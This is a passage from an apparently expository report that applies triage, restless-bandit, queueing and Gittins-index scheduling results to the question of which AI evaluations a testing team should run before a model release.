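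If the patients with the shortest time to live also need the shortest treatment, they should always go first, however many others are waiting. (The theorem requires somewhat more than shorter averages, because these patients must also be at least as likely as the others to die soon at any point.) The choice is harder when the most critical patients take longest to treat, because it then depends on how many people are waiting. When there are many of each type, the team should generally treat the less critical patients first, because it can save several of them in the time one critical patient would need. As the numbers fall, it becomes better to treat the critical ones first.

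Argon and colleagues propose a rule that compares the deaths expected among those left waiting during each possible treatment. Suppose critical patients die at a rate of 0.5 per hour and need an hour's treatment, while the others die at a rate of 0.1 per hour and need half an hour. With one of each, about 0.1 deaths are expected while the critical patient is treated and about 0.25 while the other is treated, so the critical patient goes first. With five of each, the initial death rates give 2.5 expected deaths while a critical patient is treated and 1.45 while a less critical patient is treated, so the less critical patients go first.

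They tested this rule on random cases with up to 100 patients of each type, in which critical patients took longer to treat. When patients died about as fast as the team could treat them, always putting the most critical first treated 18% fewer patients than the best policy on average, and 57% fewer in the worst case. The new rule treated 0.05% fewer on average and 6% fewer in the worst case. When patients died slowly, the new rule treated about 2% fewer on average in one set of cases. There, a simpler rule treated only 0.6% fewer. It multiplies the death rate by the treatment rate, which is the earlier comparison of ℓ/*d* with the death rate as the loss from waiting.

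A patient in this model either dies while waiting or counts as a full success. Mills (2012), in *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents*, instead lets the chance of survival fall gradually, which is closer to an evaluation that slowly loses its usefulness. Ambulances take patients from one site to one hospital, and the aim is to maximise the expected number of survivors. Mills proves a version of the exchange rule for this setting. If one class of patients loses survival chances at least as fast as another throughout the response, it should go first, even if its chances are lower at every moment. This condition is less likely to hold throughout a large incident that takes hours to clear.

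START, the most widely used American triage protocol, divides patients who need urgent treatment into "immediate" and "delayed" classes and always gives the immediate ones priority for transport. In Mills's estimates, immediate patients' chances of survival fall steeply at first, then level off because they are already low. Delayed patients' chances change little for a while before falling steeply. The best plan is to start with immediate patients, switch at some point to transporting all the delayed patients, and then return to any immediate patients who remain. Depending on the numbers, the switch may come at the very start or only after every immediate patient has been transported.

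To find the switching time, let *g*(*t*) be the survival chance of a delayed patient minus that of an immediate patient, if transported at time *t*. This gap grows until a time *t*m and then shrinks. Suppose moving all the delayed patients takes *L* minutes. Starting them slightly later loses the gap at the beginning of that block and gains the gap at its end, so the best starting time *t*\* satisfies *g*(*t*\*) = *g*(*t*\* + *L*), unless it is the earliest or latest possible time. The block therefore spans *t*m, and Mills found that centring it there was a good approximation, which gives *t*\* ≈ *t*m − *L*/2.

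In one of Mills's scenarios, *t*m is 35 minutes, a round trip averages 30 minutes, and there are 20 delayed patients. Changing only the number of ambulances changes the order in which patients go. With 15 ambulances, *L* is 40 minutes and the switch comes after 15 minutes. With 10, the switch comes after 5 minutes. With 5, the formula gives a negative time, so the delayed patients go first from the start.

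Mills compared this approximate policy with START in simulations of 50 patients, using 500 random groups of patients for each of five levels of severity. The survival curves combined Sacco's estimates with a medical expert's judgement of how they corresponded to START's classes. The table gives the average reduction in the death rate among immediate and delayed patients:

| Scenario | 5 ambulances | 10 ambulances | 15 ambulances |
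|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most severe) | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 (least severe) | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents* (Mills, Argon and Ziya, 2013) found that the order of patients mattered most when ambulances were scarce and injuries were moderately severe. In the most severe scenario, few patients could survive under any policy, and in the least severe one, delayed patients could usually wait safely. Mills and colleagues also changed the parameters of the true survival curves by up to 10% without adjusting their policy. The policy did significantly worse than START in only 2 of 7,500 cases, or 82 when the changes were up to 20%.

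An even simpler version fixes the order at the start, based on the total number of immediate and delayed patients. With 10 ambulances in the same scenario, immediate patients go first if that total is 23 or fewer, and delayed patients go first otherwise. This version saved slightly fewer people, but a responder can apply it before the patients have all been sorted. Mills reports that a similar threshold on the total worked extremely well in a related model by Jacobson, Argon and Ziya (2012).

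### From patients to evaluations

Like an ambulance crew, a testing team before a release has more items than it can handle, and some are declining faster than others. The triage results are a reason not to start automatically with the most urgent item, especially if it is long. If an evaluation would probably take the whole remaining window and might still finish late, the team may make better use of the time by running several shorter ones.

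Evaluators also have more time for calculation than paramedics do. Mills reports that emergency workers resisted Sacco's method because it needed too much data at the scene and could produce orders that were hard to follow. In one example, the order by patient score was 6, 8, 7, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3. A review of one bridge collapse found that the method would not have helped, because nobody would have entered the casualties' data before the ambulances left. A team planning several weeks of evaluations can solve the assignment problem on a laptop and solve it again whenever something changes.

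Someone has to estimate how fast each item declines. Sacco could ask physicians who had seen many injured patients deteriorate, but evaluators have much less experience of how fast a particular benchmark leaks or a finding goes out of date. The decline may also happen all at once. If a benchmark's questions appear online, the team should revise its plan that day rather than keep following the average curve it had assumed.

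The values also differ, because each life saved counts in full whatever happens to the other patients, whereas two evaluations that inform the same release decision overlap in value, as the release example showed. The assignment method and the guarantees all rely on adding up separate values. A team could treat closely related evaluations as one larger item, but this would make the durations less equal.

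Evaluators can often pause an agent run or put an analysis aside, which makes scheduling easier. Chan and Bambos cite a result that when jobs can be interrupted, a greedy rule achieves at least half of the best possible value, even if values decline in arbitrary ways. Pausing helps less when it means losing access to a model or rebuilding a test environment.

Perhaps the most important difference is that a developer chooses its release date, while nobody chooses when a patient's condition becomes hopeless. If even the best schedule leaves out an evaluation that could reveal a serious danger, the developer can postpone the release. The value lost by keeping the current date is one measure of what postponing would be worth. An outside testing body usually can't move the date itself, but it can show the developer which evaluations another week would allow.

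Finally, a disaster produces most of its casualties at once, whereas an evaluator's list keeps growing as new models and concerns appear. Master and colleagues note that their rules can still be used when new jobs arrive, but that the guarantees no longer hold.

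## Setting a price on capacity

An evaluation team whose list keeps growing cannot solve the assignment problem once and keep following the answer. In 1988 the statistician Peter Whittle proposed putting a price on each slot and deciding separately for each item whether it is worth that price. He called the items restless bandits because they change whether or not anyone works on them. Leaking benchmarks and findings that are going out of date are restless in this sense.

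Gittins's theorem does not cover restless items, and the example with items A, B and C showed that no index is always optimal for them. *Deadline Scheduling as Restless Bandits* (Yu, Xu and Tong, 2016) proves the same for jobs that arrive at random and have deadlines.

### From a limit to a price

Restless problems are hard because the limit of *m* slots in each period makes the decision about each item depend on the others. Whittle relaxed this limit so that the team only has to average *m* slots per period. It could then use ten slots one week and none the next. No real team can do that, but every real schedule also satisfies the relaxed limit, so the best result under the relaxed limit is at least as good as anything the team can achieve.

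The looser limit allows the problem to be split up by item, as if each item had its own manager who collects its value and pays a price *λ* for every slot. If *λ* is too low, the managers together ask for more than *m* slots on average, and if it is too high, they ask for fewer. At the right price they ask for an average of *m*, and their separate decisions form the best policy under the looser limit. Glazebrook notes in *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems* that the price can be either a charge for serving an item or a subsidy for leaving it alone.

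The Whittle index comes from varying this price for one item at a time:

1. Take the item in its current state and fix a price *λ* for every slot, now and later.
2. Find the manager's best plan, including all later choices, and see whether it begins by serving the item or by leaving it alone.
3. Raise *λ* from a very low value to a very high one. The item is indexable if, in every state, the manager switches only once, from serving to leaving alone.
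4. The price at which the manager switches is the item's Whittle index in that state.

The team then goes back to the real limit of *m* slots and gives them to the items with the highest indices. If items don't change while they wait and future rewards are discounted, the index is the Gittins index.

Some items are not indexable. For example, an evaluation might have a short version and a full version. The short version can run only this week, takes one slot and is worth 9. The full version can start only next week, takes two slots and is worth 12. At a price of 2 per slot, the manager should wait for the full version, which is worth 8 after subtracting the price of its slots, compared with 7 for the short version. At a price of 5, the short version is better, with a net value of 4 compared with 2. At a price of 10, neither is worth running. As the price rises, the manager switches from leaving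 the item alone this week to serving it, and then back to leaving it alone, so no single price can be its index.

Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, reports that researchers have often assumed part of the argument for indexability rather than proved it. A computer can check whether an item with *n* states is indexable, and calculate its indices, in time that grows with the cube of *n*. Banerjee and Ulukus (2026), in *Preemptive Scheduling for Age of Job Minimization in Task-Specific Machine Networks*, studied how to route jobs to groups of specialised machines, such as language models trained for one task. They could prove indexability only for jobs that are equally likely to finish in every period of work. For other jobs they combined the Whittle index with a simpler rule, and the combination did best in their simulations.

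### At a constant price, urgency drops out

Serving an item that needs one slot brings *vp*(*t*) − *λ* in period *t*. If the item's chance of success can only fall and the price is constant, this amount never rises. The manager should therefore buy a slot at once if *vp* is at least *λ*, and otherwise never. The Whittle index is the current value of *vp*, however fast it is about to fall, so Whittle's rule is the greedy rule.

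This holds for items A and B if the team has other work valuable enough to fill the second slot. A's expected value falls from 9 to 8 if it waits for that slot, and B's falls from 6 to 2. If the team has only these two items, it should serve B first. But A then takes the second slot, which another item, worth *o*, could have used. Serving B and then A brings 14, while serving A and then the other item brings 9 + *o*, so B should go first only if *o* is less than 5. A team with a permanent backlog always has another item waiting, worth about *λ*. If *λ* is 7, the team should serve A and let B expire.

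If *λ* is 4, however, both A and B are worth more than the price, and a team with one slot per period would do better to serve B first. The greedy rule gives the wrong order here, even though the overload is permanent. Under the looser limit, the team would serve both at once and use fewer slots later. With hundreds of slots per period, the number of items worth more than the price differs from the number of slots by only a small fraction of the total, and the loss per item from these collisions is small. A team with one or two evaluators will face them often.

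### When the backlog will clear

If the team expects to work through its list, slots become less scarce and their price falls. The manager of an item should then compare *vp*(*t*) minus the price of slot *t* across all the slots, and waiting may pay. Prices of 3 for the first slot and 0 for the second lead to the best plan for A and B. If the list also includes item C, which is worth 8 in either slot, prices of 6.5 and 6 do the same. The table shows what each manager would have left after paying:

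| Item | A and B only: slot 1 at 3 | A and B only: slot 2 at 0 | With C: slot 1 at 6.5 | With C: slot 2 at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | **8** | **2.5** | 2 |
| B | **3** | 2 | −0.5 | −4 |
| C | – | – | 1.5 | **2** |

Without C, B's manager buys the first slot and A's manager waits for the cheaper one. Adding C raises the price of the first slot above what B is worth, and the price then hardly falls, so B's manager buys nothing. A constant price could not put A and B in the right order, because neither manager would gain by waiting.

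A manager waits when the price falls by more than the item loses. A loses 1 by waiting and B loses 4, so B goes first if the price falls by between 1 and 4. This is the exchange rule expressed in prices. When every item takes one slot and the team knows how each will decline, solving the assignment problem gives these prices and the best plan, although a manager may be indifferent between two slots. For harder problems with a fixed end date, Niño-Mora describes index policies by Brown and Smith that use one price per period. Under certain conditions, the total shortfall of these policies grows only with the square root of the number of items, so the shortfall per item shrinks as the number of items grows.

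### Queues that people abandon

Call centres provide an independent check on the constant-price result, because callers who wait too long hang up. *The cµ/θ rule for many-server queues with abandonment* (Atar, Giat and Shimkin, 2009) studies queues in which customers of several classes keep arriving faster than the servers can serve them. For each class, waiting costs *c* per customer per unit of time, a server completes service at rate *μ*, and a waiting customer gives up at rate *θ*. The paper proves that, as the number of servers grows, giving priority to the class with the highest *cμ*/*θ* minimises the long-run average cost of waiting.

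The rule follows from a short calculation that treats customers as a steady flow. If *a* customers of a class arrive per hour, *z* servers work on that class and *q* customers are waiting, arrivals must equal departures:

*a* = *μz* + *θq*, so *q* = (*a* − *μz*)/*θ*.

Each extra server shortens the queue by *μ*/*θ* customers and saves *cμ*/*θ* per hour. Servers should therefore go to the class with the highest *cμ*/*θ*. Other things being equal, this is the class with the most patient customers, because they would otherwise wait longest and incur the highest cost.

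The team loses nothing while an evaluation waits, but it loses the evaluation's value if the evaluation expires. Atar and colleagues cover this case by charging a penalty *γ* for each customer who gives up. Customers leave at a rate of *θq*, so the penalty is equivalent to a waiting cost of *γθ* per customer. Putting that into the rule gives *γθμ*/*θ* = *γμ*, so the expiry rate cancels out. When the penalty is the forgone reward, the priority is reward times service rate. For items that each take one slot, this ranks them by their current value, as the constant-price argument did.

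Ten evaluators might receive ten urgent evaluations a week, worth 6 each and useless after a week on average, and ten non-urgent ones, worth 9 each and useful for about a month. Each evaluation takes one evaluator a week. Doing the urgent ones first would yield 60 a week, and doing the non-urgent ones first would yield 90. Postponing the non-urgent ones would lose value because twenty evaluations arrive each week and the team can complete only ten, so there would never be a quiet week in which to catch up. If the urgent ones took only half a week, their index would be 12, compared with 9 for the non-urgent ones. Five evaluators could then complete all the urgent ones while the other five worked on non-urgent ones, for a total of 105 a week.

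The triage results in the previous section suggested the opposite. When patients died slowly, a good rule was to multiply the death rate by the treatment rate, so urgency counted in full. The medical team in that model was treating a fixed group of casualties, and a patient who could safely wait would eventually get a turn.

Atar and colleagues' proof assumes that a customer who has waited an hour is no more likely to give up in the next minute than one who has just arrived. *Dynamic Scheduling of Multiclass Many-Server Queues with Abandonment* extends the approach to other patterns of patience and to general costs. The proof's assumption that the system is overloaded matters more. With spare capacity, the queues vanish in the many-server limit and any rule that keeps the servers busy does equally well. Real queues persist when demand is close to capacity, and *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass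 Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime* (2023) identifies when the *cμ*/*θ* rule puts two classes in the wrong order.

### How close Whittle's rule comes to the best

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard in general, even when the items involve no randomness. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than the NP-hard ones in earlier sections.

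Whittle conjectured that his rule would come close to the best policy when there are many items and slots. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, proved that as the numbers of items and slots grow in a fixed ratio, the best achievable reward per item approaches the upper bound from the looser limit. The reward per item under Whittle's rule approaches it too if a stability condition holds. With very many items, the share of items in each state changes almost predictably. The condition is that Whittle's rule must bring these shares to the ideal mix from any starting point, instead of, for example, letting them cycle forever. Weber and Weiss found a case where this condition fails, but their numerical work suggested that such cases are extremely rare and that the loss is tiny.

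The condition is hard to check. It always holds for identical indexable items with at most three states, but otherwise researchers often verify it only numerically, according to *Asymptotically optimal priority policies for indexable and nonindexable restless bandits* (2016). *Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was the first to remove the condition for long-run average rewards. Its method runs a simulated copy of every item alongside the real one. The copies follow the best policy under the looser limit, and because they are independent, the number given a slot stays close to *m*. The team gives slots to the real items whose copies have one, as far as capacity allows, and over time the real items' states come to match those of their copies.

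The shortfall per item shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many items reduces it tenfold. If decisions come at fixed intervals, the proof needs a milder condition, which ensures that items and copies synchronise. If decisions can come at any moment, it needs only an assumption that all earlier work shared. Hong and colleagues also show an example in which Whittle's rule loses a fixed amount per item however many items there are, while their method does not. *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (2024) presents a method whose shortfall shrinks exponentially as items are added, again without the old stability condition. For problems with a fixed end date, Niño-Mora describes a policy by Zayas-Cabán and colleagues whose guarantee requires neither stability nor indexability.

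These advances add complexity, since Hong and colleagues' method no longer ranks items by a score. They also provide little assurance for a list of five evaluations, because a guarantee for large *n* can allow a big loss when *n* is small. They are much better suited to a developer running thousands of similar agent tasks on one cluster.

### Deadlines and slack

Yu and colleagues applied Whittle's approach to jobs with deadlines, using a charging station for electric cars as their main example. Cars arrive at random, each needing *B* periods of charging within the next *T* periods. The station earns 1 for each period of charging, pays *c*₀ for the electricity, and owes a penalty *F* that rises ever more steeply with the amount of charging left undone. If *c*₀ is constant, the Whittle index is 1 − *c*₀ as long as the car has any slack, meaning that *T* is larger than *B*. Once the slack has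 gone, the index becomes

1 − *c*₀ + *β*ᵀ⁻¹[*F*(*B* − *T* + 1) − *F*(*B* − *T*)],

where *β* is the discount factor. The term in brackets is the extra penalty from missing one more period of charging.

With *c*₀ = 0.5, *F*(*B*) = 0.2*B*² and *β* close to 1, a car's deadline affects its index only when the car has no spare periods left. A car that needs three periods has an index of 0.5 whether it leaves in four periods or forty, but 0.7 if it leaves in three.

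This leaves many ties, and there are better ways to break them than at random. Yu and colleagues improved the rule by never serving one car ahead of another that had less slack and more charging left. They simulated a station with half as many chargers as parking positions and hourly electricity prices from California. The improved rule earned about 10% more than the plain index, over 25% more than always serving the car with the least slack, and more than 1.7 times as much as earliest-deadline-first. Much of its advantage over the last two rules came from charging when electricity was cheap, because neither takes prices into account. When the price of electricity was constant, serving the car with the least slack did about as well as the improved rule. An evaluator whose time costs the same every week should therefore expect little gain over serving whichever job has the least slack.

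The penalty also differs from an evaluator's, because a half-charged car is still useful but half an evaluation may be worth nothing. If an evaluation is worth *v* only when complete and has *B* slots of work left, its index at a constant price is *v*/*B* while it can still finish in time and zero afterwards. The index rises as the work proceeds, which favours finishing what the team has started. In the simulations, too, when the aim was to complete as many cars as possible, favouring cars with less charging left completed more of them than the plain index did, and favouring cars with more left completed fewer.

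Yu and colleagues prove that the plain index becomes optimal as the number of chargers grows, but only if arrivals are light. The average number of cars arriving within the longest permitted stay must be below about 37% of the number of chargers, so capacity is seldom scarce. For heavier arrivals, Niño-Mora cites another price-based index, by Hao and colleagues, that did substantially better than Whittle's in numerical tests. When the processing cost varies, Whittle's index has no such simple formula, so *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) computes it numerically.

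### Busy queues that keep up

In the case between a backlog that clears and a permanent overload, the queue never stays empty for long but keeps up, so every job is eventually finished. *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) studies a single server whose jobs cost more per hour the longer they wait. The usual method, the generalised *cμ* rule, ranks jobs by their current cost per hour multiplied by their service rate. It handles deadlines badly, because a job that costs nothing until its deadline gets no priority until it is already late.

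Their Whittle index uses the expected cost at a later age instead. For a job of age *t*, it is

*μ* × E[*c*(*t* + *X*)],

where *X* is a random look-ahead time with an average of 1/(*μ* − *a*), and *a* is the arrival rate of that class. The more jobs of a class arrive, the further ahead the index looks. Take a job that is due in a week and will cost 10 a week once late, from a class that the server completes at a rate of three a week. The generalised *cμ* rule scores it at 0. The new index is 4.1 if one such job arrives per week and 18.2 if 2.5 do. An ordinary job with a steady cost of 5 a week and a service rate of one a week scores 5, so it goes first in the quiet case and second in the busy one.

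In hundreds of simulated cases, the new index had the lowest average cost or tied for it. Its advantage was large when 90% of arrivals were short jobs with a deadline that was expensive to miss, although always putting those jobs first did just as well. When one class's costs grew linearly and the other's quadratically, the index barely improved on the generalised *cμ* rule. The index is not always optimal. If two classes differ only in how often their jobs arrive, and costs grow steadily with age, the server should take jobs in order of arrival, but the index favours the class whose jobs arrive more often.

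A heavier load makes this index respond earlier to deadlines, whereas urgency cancels out in Atar and colleagues' overloaded queue. They differ because a server that keeps up eventually does every job and only has to choose the order, while an overloaded server has to choose which jobs it will never do.

### Permanent overload or temporary surge?

A team can tell which case it is in by estimating, for each coming week, the value of the best item it would leave undone. If that value stays roughly level, a slot is worth about the same every week, and the team should rank items by expected value per slot, regardless of urgency. If the value falls towards zero, the team is in a surge and should either start with the items that lose the most value by waiting or solve the assignment problem.

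Which work should go first may depend on what happens after a release. If the next few weeks are quiet, tests that are only useful before the release should run first, and work that can be postponed should be done afterwards. If another model arrives the next day, postponed work will compete with equally valuable new work, so a test's deadline is not by itself a reason to run it.

In the example with A, B and C, treating a surge as permanent and treating a real overload as a surge each lose 3, so neither mistake is safer.

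## Learning the success probabilities while working

The rules so far assume that the team knows each success probability. But a team may know only that a new kind of test could work almost every time or hardly ever. This section assumes that the team's beliefs about these probabilities are sensible, and the next section deals with wrong beliefs.

If the team can try an item only once, and the result gives no information about other items, uncertainty about *p* doesn't change the item's expected value, which is *v* times the average of *p*. For example, if success is worth 10, an item with a known 0.5 chance of success is worth 5, and so is an item whose chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1.

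### When uncertainty is an advantage

Teams often use the same method on many tasks. Suppose one way of drawing out a model's hidden capabilities works on half of all tasks, while a new way works on either 90% or 10% of them, with equal odds. The team has two slots, and each success is worth 1. Using the old method twice brings 1.0 on average. If the team starts with the new method and it works, the belief that it is the good kind rises to 0.9, and the chance of a second success rises to 0.82. If it fails, the team goes back to the old method. The expected total is

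0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.16.

A team that had to use the new method in both slots would get only 1.0, so the gain comes from being able to switch.

Uncertainty hurts when the team needs only one success and has to keep trying the same item. Two attempts at a known chance of 0.5 succeed at least once 75% of the time. Two attempts at the uncertain item do so only 59% of the time, because if the first attempt fails, the second probably will too. Switching to a new uncertain item after a failure raises this to 75%, the same as with the known chance. Uncertainty helps when the team wants more than one success, because a success on an item suggests that further attempts at it will succeed too.

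### The Gittins index for an unknown success rate

Suppose the team starts out thinking that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). The discounted Gittins index is the highest ratio of reward to time, both expected and discounted, that any stopping rule can achieve. One simple rule is to give up if the first attempt fails and otherwise to continue for ever. With a discount factor *β* of 0.9, all the slots after the first add up to 9 discounted slots, so this rule achieves

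(0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 × 9) / (1 + 0.5 × 9) = 0.64.

Better stopping rules raise the ratio to about 0.70. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, list the index for this case as 7.028. They express it as a discounted total, so multiplying by 1 − *β* gives 0.703 per slot. The team should therefore choose an untried method over one that is known to work 70% of the time, even though it expects the untried one to work only half the time. Their table gives these values for other records:

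| Successes | Failures | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The difference between the last two columns is a bonus for uncertainty. If an untried method turns out to be excellent, the team can use it for a long time, and if it turns out to be poor, the team can drop it. The bonus shrinks as the team gathers evidence, because less is left to discover. For rewards that follow a bell curve, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that a very patient decision-maker's index for an option is close to a high quantile of the belief about its average reward. Such a decision-maker in effect judges each option by how good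 it could plausibly be.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, calculates the index by comparing the uncertain method with an alternative that pays *λ* in every slot. Write *a* = *s* + 1 and *b* = *f* + 1. The advantage of having the uncertain method available is

*V*(*a*, *b*) = max{*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *λ* + *β*[*a*/(*a* + *b*) × *V*(*a* + 1, *b*) + *b*/(*a* + *b*) × *V*(*a*, *b* + 1)], 0}.

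The index is the lowest *λ* at which this advantage is zero. To find it, a computer repeatedly works backwards from a distant final slot, checks whether *V* is positive and halves the range of possible *λ*. Edwards's program took just over four minutes to calculate 5,151 indices this way. A team can calculate the indices once and look them up afterwards.

Suppose the alternative is a method known to work 60% of the time. The team tries the new method first because its index, 0.70, is higher than 0.60. If the first attempt fails, the index drops to 0.50 and the team goes back to the old method permanently. If the first attempt succeeds and the second fails, the index is 0.63 and the team continues with the new method. A new method that works 90% of the time fails its first attempt 10% of the time, so the team will abandon such a method at least that often.

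A team that follows the index eventually settles on one option, which may not be the best one. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, call this incomplete learning. Following the index is still the best policy on average, given the team's beliefs and its discounting, because further checking would use slots that are worth more now than later. A more patient team explores more. As *β* approaches 1, the index policy comes to favour whichever option has failed the fewest times.

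### How decline by waiting shrinks the bonus

The bonus is larger when the team will have more chances to use what it learns. In Katehakis and Derman's tables, the index of an untried method falls from 0.70 at *β* = 0.9 to 0.62 at *β* = 0.75 and 0.56 at *β* = 0.5. Discounting is equivalent to a constant risk that all work ends, so a team that might lose access to a model at any moment should explore less.

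If every kind of success loses value at the same rate, the decline also acts like discounting. With a loss of one sixth per slot, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, and the index falls to 0.62.

The bonus almost disappears if only the uncertain method declines. Suppose the alternative keeps its value while successes with the new method lose a sixth of their value per slot. One success raises the expected success rate from 0.50 to 0.67, but the next success is worth five-sixths as much, so the expected value is 0.56. It falls to 0.52 after two successes and 0.46 after three. The new method is worth trying only if the alternative yields less than about 0.52, so the bonus is 0.02 instead of 0.20. A shrinking chance of success would have the same effect here as a shrinking value.

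A benchmark whose questions are leaking is one such item. By the time a team learns that the benchmark works well, the team may have little time left to use it.

### Testing before committing

Sometimes a team can learn an item's chance of success directly by running a short pilot. Suppose there is one slot and two items, each worth 10 if it succeeds and each equally likely to have a success chance of 0.9 or 0.1. Serving either item now has an expected value of 5. A pilot would reveal the first item's chance, but by the time it finished, both items' chances would have shrunk to a fraction *d* of their original values.

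If the pilot result is good, the team serves the first item for 9*d*. If it is bad, the team serves the second item, still untested, for 5*d*. The average is 7*d*, which is more than 5 only if *d* is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. With no second item, the pilot would be worthless at any *d*, since the team would serve the first item whatever the result.

Running a pilot on the second item as well would never help. The team would need it only if the first pilot gave a bad result, and then the second item is at least as good as the first whatever its pilot shows. A longer list gives the team more chances to find a good item, so if *d* is 0.9 for each pilot, the value of testing rises from 6.3 with two items towards 7.4 as the list grows. The cut-off for *d* stays at 0.71 for any number of items.

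The pilot has to be fairly accurate to be worth the delay. If it is right only 80% of the time, testing is worth 6.2*d* and the cut-off rises to 0.81. Testing is also less attractive when the team already has a good option. If the second item has a known chance of 0.8, serving it now is worth 8, while testing the first item is worth (9*d* + 8*d*)/2 = 8.5*d*, so testing is better only if *d* is above 0.94.

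### Jobs of unknown length

A pilot can also reveal how long an item will take. *Scheduling with Testing* (Levi, Magnanti and Shaposhnik, 2019) studies a team that divides its time between testing jobs and doing them. As *Scheduling with Obligatory Tests* (2024) summarises the model, each job's length and importance come from a known probability distribution, a test reveals both, and the team minimises the average finishing time weighted by importance. Shaposhnik's *Exploration vs. exploitation* contrasts this with the usual problem of learning an unknown distribution, because the team already knows how common long jobs are and tests to find out which jobs are long.

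The resulting policies test a first batch of jobs and then work through the list in order of expected length per unit of importance. *Scheduling with Testing of Heterogeneous Jobs* extends the model to jobs that are uncertain in different ways. In numerical experiments, its policies came within 0.1% of the best possible result on average and within 10% in rare worst cases.

*Test or Run?* (Rozhoň, 2026) gives a rule for deciding when testing saves time on a long list of jobs. Suppose half of all jobs take 1 day and half take 15, and a test takes 1 day. The team could test a job, finish it at once if it is short and put it aside if it is long. This takes 1.5 days on average and completes a job half the time, so it uses 3 days per completed job. An untested job takes 8 days on average, so the team should start by testing. If a test took more than 3.5 days, testing would use more than 8 days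 per completed job, and the team should start working without it. The Gittins index for jobs of unknown length uses the same ratio of expected time to probability of completion.

Testing is less useful on a short list because putting a long job aside lets fewer other jobs finish sooner. With two jobs, a one-day test of the first lowers the average finishing time from 12 days to 11.25, but a test longer than 1.75 days would raise it above 12. Even on a long list, it may be best to test only some of the jobs. Under Rozhoň's rule, the team then does the untested jobs and leaves the jobs it knows to be long until last.

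Rozhoň's method learns the distribution from a small random sample of the jobs, so the team doesn't need to know it in advance. On long lists with a fixed limit on job length, the method performs almost as well on average as any policy that is given all the lengths but not which job each belongs to. Rozhoň also checked the main results with the proof checker Lean.

Another set of results does not require probabilities. In *An Adversarial Model for Scheduling with Testing* (2017), a job can always be done in a known time *u*, and a test of length *t* may reveal a quicker way. For example, an evaluation might have a standard ten-day protocol, and a short pilot might show that a few days are enough. The worst case for skipping the test is that the job would have taken no time after it, so the team spends *u* instead of *t*. The worst case for testing is that there is no quicker way, so the team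 spends *t* + *u* instead of *u*. The ratios for these two cases, *u*/*t* and 1 + *t*/*u*, are equal when *u*/*t* is about 1.618, the golden ratio. A team that tests only the jobs where *u*/*t* is above this value takes at most 1.618 times as long in total as it would with perfect foresight.

The guarantee is weaker for finishing times, because the order of the jobs matters too. *Scheduling with Testing* (Buld and Schulz, 2026) allows jobs to differ in importance and in the length of their tests. Its method keeps the weighted total of finishing times within 2.32 times the best possible, or 2.15 times on average if the team randomises some of its choices. A team with reasonable estimates of the probabilities would usually do better by using them, since these rules guard against the worst case even when it is very unlikely.

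### Patients of unknown type

In the triage models from the earlier section on declining items, someone had already sorted the patients. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2017), in *Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions*, study a single provider in a war zone or very poor region who must both sort and treat patients, and so can't treat anyone while sorting.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose *n* patients are waiting, and each is equally likely to be urgent or mild. Every hour of waiting does 9 units of harm to an urgent patient and 1 unit to a mild one, so the average is 5. Treatment takes one hour. If the provider examines one patient first and the patient is mild, that patient can go last. The other *n* − 1 patients each wait an hour less, which saves 5(*n* − 1), and the mild patient waits *n* − 1 hours longer, which costs *n* − 1. This happens half the time, so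 the expected saving is 2(*n* − 1). An examination lasting *s* hours delays everyone, at a cost of 5*ns*. It is therefore worthwhile only if

*s* < 0.4(*n* − 1)/*n*.

With one patient, the time limit for the examination is zero, because there is no order to change. The examination must take less than 12 minutes with two patients and less than about 22 with ten, and the limit approaches 24 minutes as the group grows. Sun and colleagues define one policy that sends everyone through triage before any treatment begins and another that exempts the last patient.

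Providers also make mistakes in triage. In 2009, Argon and Ziya studied a queue in which the provider sees only an imperfect sign of each person's type. They found that when harm rises steadily with waiting time, ranking people by their probability of being the priority type is better than sorting them into a fixed number of classes. In the example, a patient with a 70% chance of being urgent has an expected harm of 6.6 per hour and should go before one with a 60% chance, whose expected harm is 5.8. Labelling both "urgent" would lose this distinction. Li and Glazebrook later used Bayesian methods for the harder case in which patients may also die while they wait.

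### When the rate of decline is unknown

In a rotting bandit, the team must learn how fast each option is getting worse while using it. In the earlier problems, the team either had to learn a fixed success rate or already knew the rate of decline. In the standard model, from *Rotting Bandits* (2017), an option's average reward depends on how many times the team has used it, and never rises with use. An attack on a model's safeguards might behave like this if the developer's filters learn from every attempt. This differs from decline by failure because the option itself gets worse, even when the attempts succeed.

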